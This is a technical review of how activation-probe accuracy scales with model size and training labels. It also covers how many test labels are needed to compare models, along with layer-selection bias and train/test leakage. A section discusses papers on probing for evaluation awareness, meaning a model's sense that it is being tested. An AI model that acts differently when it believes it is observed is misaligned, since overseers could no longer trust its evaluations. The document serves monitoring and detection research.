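For the 72-billion-parameter model with 480 labels, the error floor is $0.15\times72^{-0.22}$, or about 0.059. $D\sqrt N$ is about 4,070, so 3,400/7,470, or 45.5%, of the distance between an error of 0.5 and the floor remains. The error is then $0.059+0.441\times0.455$, or 0.26. The same calculation leaves 73% of the distance for the 7-billion model and 91% for the 0.5-billion model. The table gives the error at several label counts.

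| Training labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B | Gap, 0.5B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 480 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

### Few labels need not produce a tie

Under this law, every probe does far worse with 480 labels than it could with more, but the gap between the smallest and largest models is wider than it is with a million labels. A shortage of labels makes the three models look alike only when it leaves every probe close to guessing. The real gap at 480 labels was probably wider than the law predicts, because the 72-billion-parameter model's measured error was about 0.20, not the predicted 0.26.

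The ordinary last-token probe follows the same size law with different constants. Its error falls more gradually as labels are added, so Wu and Wei give its label term an extra exponent $g$:

$$\frac{B^g}{B^g+(D\sqrt N)^g},\qquad B=304,\quad g=0.61\ \text{for Qwen2.5}.$$

This probe starts learning with far fewer labels. On truth judgement, it covers half the distance to its error floor with about 1,790 labels on the 0.5-billion model, 99 on the 7-billion model and 15 on the 72-billion model. These values imply that about 69%, 28% and 11% of the distance remains with 480 labels. The resulting gap in error between the smallest and largest models is roughly 0.3, which a team using ordinary probes would easily detect.

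The largest Qwen2.5 model has activations nine times as wide as the smallest, yet its probe needs about a hundredth of the labels to get halfway. This is the opposite of the example with two normal clouds, where the better model had wider activations and needed more labels to show its advantage. A likely reason is that the relevant direction stands out more in the larger Qwen2.5 model. Whatever the cause, the training-label explanation works poorly for models of one family that differ greatly in size.

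It does better for models that are closer in size. The next table shows how many labels CC++ probes on two Qwen2.5 models needed to reach a given error on two of the tasks.

| Target probe error | Sycophancy, 3B | Sycophancy, 7B | Prompt injection, 3B | Prompt injection, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 810 | 870 | 280 | 250 |
| 0.15 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 0.10 | 2,800 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 8,200 |

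On prompt injection, the models tie with about 1,500 labels, but the larger one then reaches an error of 0.10 with little more than half as many labels as the smaller. On sycophancy, they perform alike down to an error of 0.10. The size law for that task puts their error floors at 0.07 and 0.05, so their errors probably diverge with more labels. The dataset can't have caused this tie, because a 14-billion-parameter model reached an error of 0.05. On truth judgement, the 3-billion model is ahead for a while, reaching an error of 0.20 with 3,100 labels, while the 7-billion model needed 6,200. So with only a few thousand labels, a modest difference between neighbouring model sizes can be hidden or reversed.

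### Same size, different developers

The label law holds in all five families, with different constants for each. The table compares the families at 8 billion parameters, using the constants fitted for CC++ on truth judgement.

| Family | Effect of doubling size on error | Error at 8B, 480 labels | Error at 8B, a million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | × 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4 | × 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
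| Ministral-3 | × 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-3 | × 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | × 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The range of probe errors across models is 0.23 with 480 labels and 0.05 with a million. The gap between Ministral-3 and Qwen2.5 falls from 0.08 to at most 0.01. Adding labels shrinks the differences in these cases because the models differ more in how many labels their probes need than in how accurate the probes eventually become.

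Some models of different sizes still have nearly the same probe accuracy with a million labels, so a shortage of training labels can't be the reason. In the Ministral-3 family, the largest model has 3.6 times as many parameters as the smallest, but according to the size law, its probe error on truth judgement is only about 0.01 lower.

### Why a plateau in AUROC may not be one

AUROC can't exceed 1, so equal proportional reductions in error add less to it as a probe approaches that limit. Under the size law for truth judgement, each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the error (1 − AUROC) by 0.60. As models grow from 1 billion to 10 billion and then 100 billion parameters, the error falls from 0.150 to 0.090 and then 0.054. AUROC therefore rises from 0.850 to 0.910 (6.0 points) and then to 0.946 (3.6 points). The AUROC curve bends as if it were reaching a ceiling, even though both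 steps have the same height on a logarithmic plot of error.

A real ceiling would also be visible on the logarithmic plot. If something in the dataset added 0.05 to every error, the three errors would be 0.200, 0.140 and 0.104, so the first step would multiply the error by 0.70 and the second by 0.74. The steps would keep shrinking, and the line would flatten out at 0.05. Wu and Wei looked for such a constant by fitting two other formulas that include one. On Qwen2.5, the best-fitting constant was zero for five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 for policy violation. There is therefore little sign that these datasets limit the probes on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

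Whether models separate can depend on the choice of scale. Between 480 labels and a million, the gap in AUROC between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models narrows from 0.21 to 0.12, but the ratio of the smaller model's error to the larger's rises from 1.8 to 3. A logarithmic scale also has a drawback, since it puts errors of 0.002 and 0.001 as far apart as 0.4 and 0.2, although a small test set can't distinguish the first two.

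The straight line on logarithmic axes had appeared earlier in models that learn from images and their captions. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports that linear classifiers on such models kept improving with scale and followed this pattern when the models were trained on the same kind of data. Results with very few labels were less regular. Wu and Wei cite work by Zhai and colleagues, who gave probes ten labelled images per class and fitted a law with an error floor that more computing power did not remove.

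*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby et al., 2026) reports that, across 12 models, AUROC rises by about 5% for every tenfold increase in parameters. The truth law gives similar increases of 7% from 1 to 10 billion parameters and 4% from 10 to 100 billion. The two must diverge as AUROC approaches its maximum of 1, where it can't rise by another 5%.

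Some plateaus remain on a logarithmic scale. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses probes that also learn how much weight to give each token. It reports mean AUROCs of 0.887 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 for a Gemma model with 27 billion and 0.916 for a Llama model with 70 billion. The errors are 0.113, 0.087 and 0.084. The error fell by about 3% from the Gemma model to the larger Llama model, whereas the truth law would give 19%. These two models come from different families, so the Gemma model may be good for its size, but on this evidence they perform almost equally on either scale.

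### A tie as a forecast

Wu and Wei tested their laws by fitting them to the smaller models of a family and predicting the next size up. With the most labels available, the predicted probe error was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. They also tested a simple rule that predicts a larger model will have the same probe error as the largest model already tested. The table shows how often each method came within 0.02 when predicting the four larger Qwen2.5 models from the three smallest, which have up to 3 billion parameters.

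| Predicted model | Size law | Same error as the 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, predicting a tie worked as well as using the law. For models with 14 billion parameters or more, a predicted tie was usually wrong, even with plentiful labels. Models within a factor of two or three in size will therefore often score nearly the same, although the underlying trend continues.

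The laws can also help a team decide whether to buy more labels or use a larger model. In one test on truth judgement, the 7-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.14 with 10,000 labels. The laws predicted that reaching the target of 0.13 would take 14,900 labels with that model or 7,230 with the 14-billion-parameter one. The options were compared by multiplying parameters by labels. This product was slightly lower for the larger model, and measurements gave the same result. Across the 45 cases in which the product for one option was at least twice that for the other, using the laws led to the correct choice in 33. Switching to a larger model once the current model's curve had flattened was correct in 26.

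### How far the laws reach

The size law fits better than the label law. On truth judgement, every Qwen2.5 model is within 0.012 of the size law's line at a million labels. Across all label counts, the label law's predictions differ from the measured error by a root mean square of 0.030 and by 0.115 at worst. Since 0.030 is larger than many of the differences a team would want to detect, the label law can roughly describe a whole curve but is a poor way to rank two similar models. Extrapolating to more labels is also uncertain. When Wu and Wei fitted the law on up to 100,000 labels and predicted the error at a million, the prediction was within 0.02 for 52% of CC++ probes and 76% of last-token probes.

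Estimating the exponent $\alpha$ requires a wide range of model sizes. From pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei obtained values between −0.08 and 0.57. The negative value means that in one pair the larger model had the higher error. When they used four consecutive sizes at a time, the values fell between 0.17 and 0.25. Two models are too few to show whether probe error falls with size.

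Policy violation fits the size law least well, perhaps because its labels are likely to be noisier, coming from a mixture of human votes, category lists and language models acting as judges. This task best supports the idea that the dataset sets the ceiling. In the Gemma-4 family, $\alpha$ is only 0.04 on this task, so a sixfold increase in size lowers the error by about 7%. On Qwen2.5, the fitted constant for this task could be as high as 0.023 within its margin of error. The size law predicts an error of 0.064 for the 72-billion-parameter model, so wrong labels that no model could predict might account for up to about a third of it.

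Label errors can also follow a pattern that a probe learns. An automatic check flagged a doubtful label in 5.26% of the general-harm pairs, mostly because a request labelled harmful seemed too mild or unclear. If those labels were wrong at random, the error could hardly fall below 0.026, but the size law gives about 0.01 for the largest model. The probes presumably learned which of the two requests Claude had written as the harmful one, even in pairs where others would disagree with the label.

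On truth judgement, larger models may do better simply because they have learned more facts. A model can't tell which military branch a person served in if its training data never mentioned them. Wu and Wei tried to remove this advantage from the sycophancy task by keeping only facts that a small Qwen2.5 model judged correctly in both the true and the false version. The filter is weak, because about one pair in eight passed, and a model answering "yes" or "no" at random would pass one in four. General harm is better evidence, because it depends much less on obscure facts, and on Qwen2.5 its error falls almost twice as steeply with model size ($\alpha = 0.41$).

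The error floor depends on the model, the probe type and the dataset. On truth judgement with a million labels, the smallest Qwen2.5 model has an error of 0.18 with CC++ and about 0.26 with the last-token probe, while on the two largest models the probe types differ by less than 0.005. Changing the probe can therefore widen or narrow the gap between models. Replacing the linear classifier on the last token with a small neural network changed AUROC by an average of only −0.001 across 13 models. The information the last-token probe misses on small models therefore seems to be in other layers or at other tokens, rather than encoded nonlinearly in the same vector.

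A probe's error floor depends on the model's training as well as its size, so a small, well-trained model can tie with a larger one. In OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error on truth judgement was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.111 in the released base model and 0.096 in the chat version.

### Evaluation awareness, where the trend is disputed

Few studies have a million labels, and two papers on evaluation awareness used only 203 pairs of contrasting prompts to fit their probes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that probe scores rise with model size as a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied nearly the same method to 11 models from three families, including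 six sizes of Qwen2.5, and found no such law.

| Family | Peak AUROC, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 0.873, 0.694 |

Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis, citing its unusual patterns across layers and earlier reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark data. Qwen's scores also did not rise with model size, so leaving it out made the trend look more general than it was. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the test items and found none.

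The scoring method may have strengthened the upward trend too. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction and reported the best layer. Scored this way, even a useless probe gets a score above zero, and the best of many useless probes scores higher than the best of a few. Larger models usually have more layers (Llama's 70-billion-parameter model has 80 and its 8-billion-parameter model has 32), so their best score is chosen from more probes.

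Neither paper directly contradicts Wu and Wei. Both fitted a mean-difference direction to artificial prompts and tested it on a separate benchmark of 400 items, so a low score may mean that the direction transfers badly rather than that the information is missing. The wording of the prompts can also change such trends. Since neither paper varied the number of contrasting pairs, nobody knows whether Qwen2.5 7B would still score below the 3-billion-parameter model if the probes were trained on more labels.

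## How many test labels a comparison between models needs

The training labels affect how accurate a probe is, but researchers can measure that accuracy only as precisely as the number of test labels allows. Probes on two models may differ in accuracy and still score nearly the same on a small test set. Before explaining a tie, researchers should check whether the test set was large enough to detect a difference.

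### The margin of error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The quantity of interest is then a probe's accuracy $a$ on the whole population. With $n$ independent test examples, the observed accuracy varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation, known as the standard error, of

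$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

In the invented example, the probe on model B labels 103 of the 120 test sentences correctly, or 85.8%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.858\times0.142/120}$, or about 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction, so B's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 92%. The scores of A and C, 84.2% and 86.7%, are well inside this range. Halving the 6-point margin would take four times as many test sentences.

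The factor 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is too poor for test sets of fewer than a few hundred examples. In their simulations, where the true accuracy was known, nominal 95% intervals from 100 examples contained it only 92.5% of the time. The method also works poorly when measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a probe labels all 120 sentences correctly, for example, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

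Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy $\hat a$ runs between

$$\frac{\hat a+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The Wilson interval for 120 correct answers out of 120 runs from 96.9% to 100%. For B's 103 correct answers, it runs from 78.5% to 91.0%, which is about one percentage point lower than the usual interval and just as wide. The choice of interval therefore matters a lot for a nearly perfect probe but hardly at all for the three probes in the example.

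### Comparing two probes on the same sentences

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, as researchers often do, wastes information when both probes labelled the same test sentences. If the sample happens to contain many hard sentences, both scores fall, and much of that fall cancels out in the difference between them.

Suppose the probes on models A and C share 11 errors. The 120 sentences then divide as follows.

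| | C right | C wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 96 | 5 |
| A wrong | 8 | 11 |

Only 13 sentences are discordant, meaning that one probe is right and the other wrong. The other 107 contribute nothing to the gap, which is $(8-5)/120$, or 2.5 points. If $\psi$ is the discordant share and $\delta$ the gap, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{(\psi-\delta^2)/n}$, or 3.0 points here. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from separate samples, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and the team would need 2.3 times as many sentences for the same precision. Miller calls this gain from pairing "free" because it takes no extra data.

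McNemar's test uses the discordant examples alone. If the two probes are equally accurate, each discordant sentence is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 13 tosses split at least as unevenly as 5 to 8:

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{13}{k}\frac{1}{2^{13}}=\frac{2\times2380}{8192}\approx0.58.$$

Two equally accurate probes would therefore produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time. For a p-value below 0.05, the 13 sentences would have to split 2 to 11 or more unevenly, a gap of at least 7.5 points. With five or fewer discordant sentences, no split can be significant, because even 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.0625.

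AUROC depends on how a probe ranks all the examples, so there are no discordant examples to count. A common alternative is the bootstrap. The team draws 120 sentences at random from its test set, with repeats allowed, recalculates both AUROCs on that draw, and records the difference. The spread of these differences over thousands of draws estimates the margin of error. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for accuracy are also too narrow in small samples.

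### How large a gap a test set can reveal

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two probes scored on the same examples, the number of test examples this takes follows from counting net wins, the discordant examples that favour the better probe minus those that favour the other. The average number of net wins is $n\delta$. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{n\psi}$ if the probes are equally accurate and $\sqrt{n(\psi-\delta^2)}$ if the gap is $\delta$. A result is significant when the net wins exceed $1.96\sqrt{n\psi}$. For this to happen 80% of the time, $n\delta$ must be 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, so

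$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The table gives the number of test examples needed for 80% power.

| True gap | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 155 | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 430 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed, and halving the discordant share halves it. The formula is for the large-sample version of McNemar's test. The exact version used above is more conservative and needs roughly $2/\delta$ extra examples, which is 40 for a 5-point gap and 100 for a 2-point gap.

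With 120 sentences, 10% of them discordant, the exact test would detect a true 5-point gap only about 31% of the time and an 8-point gap about 78% of the time. The team's test set can therefore reveal only large differences.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, reached similar figures by simulation. For a 2-point accuracy gap, when exactly one model is correct on 10% of examples, they found a power of about 0.25 with 500 test examples and nearly 0.80 with 2,000. With 500 examples, only an unusually large observed gap is statistically significant, so significant results overstate the 2-point gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. Studies with small test sets will therefore miss many real differences and exaggerate some of those they detect.

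Test sets with more than a thousand examples can also be too small. For MRPC, a language-understanding task in the GLUE benchmark, Card and colleagues estimated that 1,725 test examples could reliably show an improvement over the best model if it was at least 1.6 points. Papers had claimed improvements averaging 0.6 points on this task.

To use the formula, a team has to estimate the discordant share before collecting the test labels. The best source is a set of examples that both probes have already labelled. Card and colleagues also fitted a rule to the predictions of ten strong models on GLUE. Under this rule, the share of examples on which two models are both right or both wrong is about $0.41+0.58\times(\text{lower accuracy})-0.47\times(\text{gap})$. For A and C, this share is 89%. The remaining 11% are discordant, which happens to match the 13 sentences out of 120. The rule is only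 a rough guide here because the ten models were not linear probes.

Comparing more than two models requires more test labels. Three models make three pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level can raise the chance of at least one false positive to almost 15%. Dividing the 5% among the three tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 415 examples instead of about 310.

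### A non-significant difference is not evidence of a tie

The 95% interval for the gap between models A and C runs from 3.4 points in A's favour to 8.4 points in C's favour. It includes both zero and the 8-point gap between true accuracies of 82% and 90%, which was one possible explanation for the team's scores. The p-value of 0.58 therefore does not mean that the two models are probably equal.

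To show that two probes perform alike, a team needs an equivalence test. The team first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest gap it would treat as negligible. It then tests, each at the 5% level, the claim that C is better by at least $\Delta$ and the claim that A is better by at least $\Delta$. If it rejects both, it has evidence that the true gap is smaller than the margin. In practice, the team checks whether a 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. For A and C, this interval runs from −2.4 to 7.4 points, so the team can't claim equality within 2 points, or even 5.

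If the true gap is zero, the number of test examples needed for 80% power is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,\psi}{\Delta^2}.$$

The value 1.645 replaces 1.96 because each test is one-sided. The value 1.28 replaces 0.84 because both tests have to succeed, so each can fail only 10% of the time. With 10% discordant examples and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives about 2,140 test labels. If the true gap is 1 point, the requirement rises to about 6,200, because the interval then has only 1 point of room on one side. With only 120 sentences, the smallest margin the team could plan for is about 8.4 points.

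The equivalence margin depends on a judgement about how large a gap matters, and it should reflect how accurate the probes are. A 2-point gap matters little between probes that are right 70% of the time, but at 95% accuracy it amounts to 40% of the remaining errors. With a very large test set, a gap can be both statistically significant and negligible. For example, two probes might be compared on 36,000 test examples, the number Wu and Wei used, with exactly one probe right on 10% of them. A 1-point gap would then almost always be significant, and the equivalence test would almost always place it within 2 points.

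### Simulated power for real probes

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated how many examples it takes to distinguish particular pairs of probes by applying McNemar's test to gradually larger datasets. Some of their comparisons involved BERT and GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors like fastText. Another involved a copy of BERT they had damaged by briefly training it on scrambled text. The tasks were to identify a sentence's tense, its length, or whether two neighbouring words had changed places.

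| Comparison | Task | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT | Swapped words | 256 were enough |
| GloVe with and without stronger noise | Tense | 1,024 were enough |
| GloVe with and without weaker noise | Tense | Up to 16,384 needed |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 1,024 too few, 4,096 enough |
| Logistic regression and small neural network, both on BERT | Sentence length | 3,072 needed |
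| Logistic regression and small neural network, both on BERT | Swapped words | 16,384 too few |

BERT and GloVe are very different models, yet a test set more than eight times the size of the invented team's was too small to distinguish them reliably. Some of the probing datasets that Zhu and colleagues list have only about 500 test examples. On the swapped-words task, the failure to distinguish the two probes with 16,384 examples is more informative because, by the formula above, that many examples would normally reveal a 1-point gap even if 20% were discordant. The neural network therefore probably adds almost nothing on that task.

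These figures depend on the number of training labels as well as test labels. Zhu and colleagues kept four training examples for every test example, so the 4,096 test examples came with 16,384 training examples. A larger dataset improved both the probes and the measurement, and the results don't separate the two effects.

The gap measured in a small pilot study is a poor basis for choosing a sample size. Pilots comparing BERT and GloVe on 256, 4,096 and 16,384 test examples gave gaps in average loss of 0.049, 0.009 and 0.032. Because the required sample size depends on the square of the gap, the first two pilots lead to requirements that differ by a factor of 29. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter.

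### An error in the recommended training sizes

Zhu and colleagues also used a bound from learning theory to recommend numbers of training labels. Suppose a probe can have $K$ different settings of its weights. With probability at least $1-q$, every setting's error on $n$ training examples is within

$$B=\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(2/q)}{2n}}$$

of its true error. The setting that does best in training is then at most $2B$ worse than the best possible one. If two probes differ by a gap $G$ of more than $4B$, imperfect fitting can't account for the whole gap, which requires

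$$n>\frac{8\,[\ln K+\ln(2/q)]}{G^2}.$$

The recommended number of labels is about $384/G^2$ for comparing BERT with GloVe and with BERT's damaged copy. These recommendations match the formula with $q=10^{-8}$ and the preprint's value of $K$, $2^{32}\times(D+1)$ for a probe on $D$ activations. That value is wrong because each of the $D+1$ weights can take any of $2^{32}$ values independently of the others. The correct value is $(2^{32})^{D+1}$.

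With BERT's 768 activations, the correction raises $\ln K$ from 29 to about 17,060 and the recommendations roughly 350-fold. For BERT against GloVe with a gap of 0.032, the recommendation rises from about 370,000 training labels to more than 130 million. This figure is too large to help with planning because the bound covers the worst case for every possible setting of the weights. The simulated power results don't use $K$, so the error doesn't affect them, and they remain the useful part of the work.

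### Test examples that belong together

All the calculations so far assume that test examples are independent. Test labels, like training labels, provide less information when several come from the same document or template, because those examples tend to be easy or hard together. If examples come in groups of $m$ and the correlation between two results in the same group is $\rho$, grouping multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$.

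In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of this grouping on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its arithmetic templates into many variants. When the sample was 100 problems from 100 different templates, a language model's score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Confidence intervals that ignored the grouping were no wider than those for 100 templates, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

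Correlation within groups can be much lower. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks, Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between tasks from the same code repository. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of at random from all of them, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0. The correlation in a probing dataset could fall anywhere between these cases. If the team's 120 sentences came from 30 documents, four from each, and $\rho$ were 0.2, they would give only as much precision as 75 independent sentences, and the margin of error on one score would grow from about 6 points to 8.

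When two models are compared, the relevant correlation is between differences in their results, not between the results themselves. A document that is hard for both probes has little effect on the gap. Miller gives a version of the standard error that handles this, where $x_i$ is the difference between the two probes' results on example $i$, $\bar x$ is the average difference, and the inner sum covers the examples in one group $c$:

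$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(x_i-\bar x)\Big)^2}.$$

This estimate needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. Ordinary intervals, widened using a correlation estimated from earlier data, contained it between 93% and 98% of the time. A team with few documents can do the same if it has similar older annotations.

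What counts as an example also depends on the claim being tested. In the 2026 study *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four models for the category of 215 prompts and compared the order in which 16 categories became linearly decodable across the layers. For a correlation between two such orderings, the sample size is 16, not 215. Bouwens reports 80% power only for rank correlations of about 0.65 or more. By the usual approximation, Bouwens would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about half the time, and detecting one of 0.3 would take about 85 categories. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late layers and does not interpret the exact rankings, which is right for a sample this small.

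### Examples that link the training and test sets

Dependence between training and test examples is a different problem because it can shift the scores themselves. For example, a dataset of minimal pairs might include "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". If a team splits the statements at random, with 80% for training, about 80% of the test statements will have their partner in the training set. If the Paris statement is in the training set, a probe with thousands of weights can learn that statements about the Eiffel Tower are true. It then gives the Rome statement the same label, which is wrong because the two statements in a pair always have opposite labels.

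A probe that had learned only topics would get all of these statements wrong and half of the remaining 20% right, for an accuracy of 10%. Real probes also learn something about truth, so the effect is smaller, but it can still pull accuracy below chance. The effect may also differ between models, since some represent the topic more strongly than others.

The same thing can happen without explicit pairs. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about one country, five true and five false. If the training set includes all five true statements and three of the false ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that learned from the training set that statements about this country are usually true would get both wrong.

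The bias goes the other way when related examples share a label, as paraphrases do. The probe can then label a test example correctly because the training set contains a near-copy, so its score rises even though it detects the property no better. If this lifts every model close to 100%, it can also make the models appear tied.

Keeping each pair, document or template on one side of the split solves both problems, if the team knows which examples belong together. In Qiu's first analysis, no template appeared on both sides, but most of the underlying questions did, because the benchmark derives several templates from each question. Splitting by question instead barely changed the main result, though nobody could have known this beforehand.

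### Getting more from 600 labels

With cross-validation, the team can test on all 600 annotated sentences, not just 120. It divides them into five parts, keeping related sentences together. For each model, it trains five probes, each on a different set of four parts, and tests each probe on the remaining part, so every sentence is tested once. The standard error of a single score falls from 3.2 points to about 1.4. If one model's probe is right and the other's is wrong on 10% of the sentences, the gap that McNemar's test would detect with 80% power falls from about 8 points to less than 4.

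These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the five probes are not independent. Any two share three quarters of their training sentences, so an unlucky set of training labels can affect several parts at once. Repeating the procedure with new random divisions averages out the variation due to the split but adds no sentences. If the team ran it 100 times and divided the standard error by ten, it would badly understate the uncertainty.

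McNemar's test also treats the fitted probes as fixed. Card and colleagues distinguish between comparing two trained models and comparing two ways of training them, where random variation in training also matters. A comparison of what two language models make linearly accessible is closer to the second kind. With a different set of 480 training sentences, the probe on A might beat the probe on C. Researchers with enough labels should therefore test the gap on one pair of fitted probes, and also fit both probes on several separate training samples to check whether the same model scores higher each time. They should choose each model's layer without using the test labels, since none of these tests accounts for the gain from picking the best layer.

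## How the choice of layer and prompt shapes a peak score

A peak score is the highest of many scores, so it is usually due partly to luck. Each layer's test score is its true accuracy plus a chance error, and the layer with the highest score tends to be one whose error was positive. Prompt wording can matter even more. For one common kind of probe, it can change which of several models appears to score highest.

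### Why the best of many layers scores too high

Suppose the probes on ten layers of model B all have a true accuracy of 85.8%. With 120 test sentences, each observed score has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 5 points, too high. The team would report a peak of about 91%. The bias grows slowly with the number of layers, to about 6.4 points for 28 layers and 7.8 for 80.

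Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions in which a jar worth $8 sold for $10.01 on average.

The layers of a real model are far from independent. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and all the probes face the same test sentences. An error that every layer shares moves all the scores together and has no effect on which one wins. Only the errors specific to each layer matter. If the layers are equally accurate and any two of their probes disagree on a share $\psi$ of the $n$ test sentences, the variance of the gap between two layers is $\psi/n$. Each layer contributes half of it, so

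$$\text{bias}\approx m_N\sqrt{\frac{\psi}{2n}},$$

where $m_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ standard normal values, 1.54 for ten layers. Independent probes with 85.8% accuracy would disagree on 24% of sentences, which gives the 5 points above. If they disagree on only 5%, the bias is 2.2 points with 120 test sentences and 1.0 point with 600. True differences between layers reduce it further, since a layer that is 10 points better than the rest will nearly always win without any luck.

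### Choosing the layer on separate data

The team can remove the bias by setting aside some of its 480 training sentences, choosing each model's layer on those, and scoring only that layer on the test sentences. The chosen layer may be slightly worse than the best one, but its test score is an unbiased estimate of its own accuracy because the test errors didn't influence the choice. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with cross-validation on the training data, keeping paired examples together.

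*Character Information in Language Models* measured how much the choice of layer affects the peak score for 16 language models and eleven tasks, such as naming the last letter of a word. Each task had 800 examples in three parts, and the probes used twelve evenly spaced layers of each model. To score each part, the authors used the layer with the highest average accuracy on the other two. The ordinary peak was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than this score, depending on the task. For twelve independent, equally good layers and 80% accuracy, the formula gives a difference of 0.023. The difference was not consistently larger for deeper models, which is expected because every model had the same number of candidate layers. The choice of layer was not fully independent of the part being scored, because the probes used to make that choice had trained partly on that part.

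The difference can be much larger. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed six models of electrical brain recordings. Choosing the layer on the test set rather than the validation set raised the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer only because of this choice. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the 0.034, because the validation and test recordings came from different people on two of the three datasets, and a layer that suited one group could suit the other poorly.

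Searching more candidates can also inflate the best score. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,024 attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) in the language model Mistral 7B for heads that arrange demographic groups as the groups' survey answers do. For groups defined by age and party, the best head reached a correlation of 0.74, but only 0.59 to 0.63 when Robbani chose and scored it on separate data. Robbani also shuffled the groups' labels many times and recorded the best head's correlation after each shuffle. Although the shuffled labels meant nothing, the highest 5% of these correlations were above a threshold that ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. The same test works for a probe's peak over layers if the researcher repeats the whole search after every shuffle.

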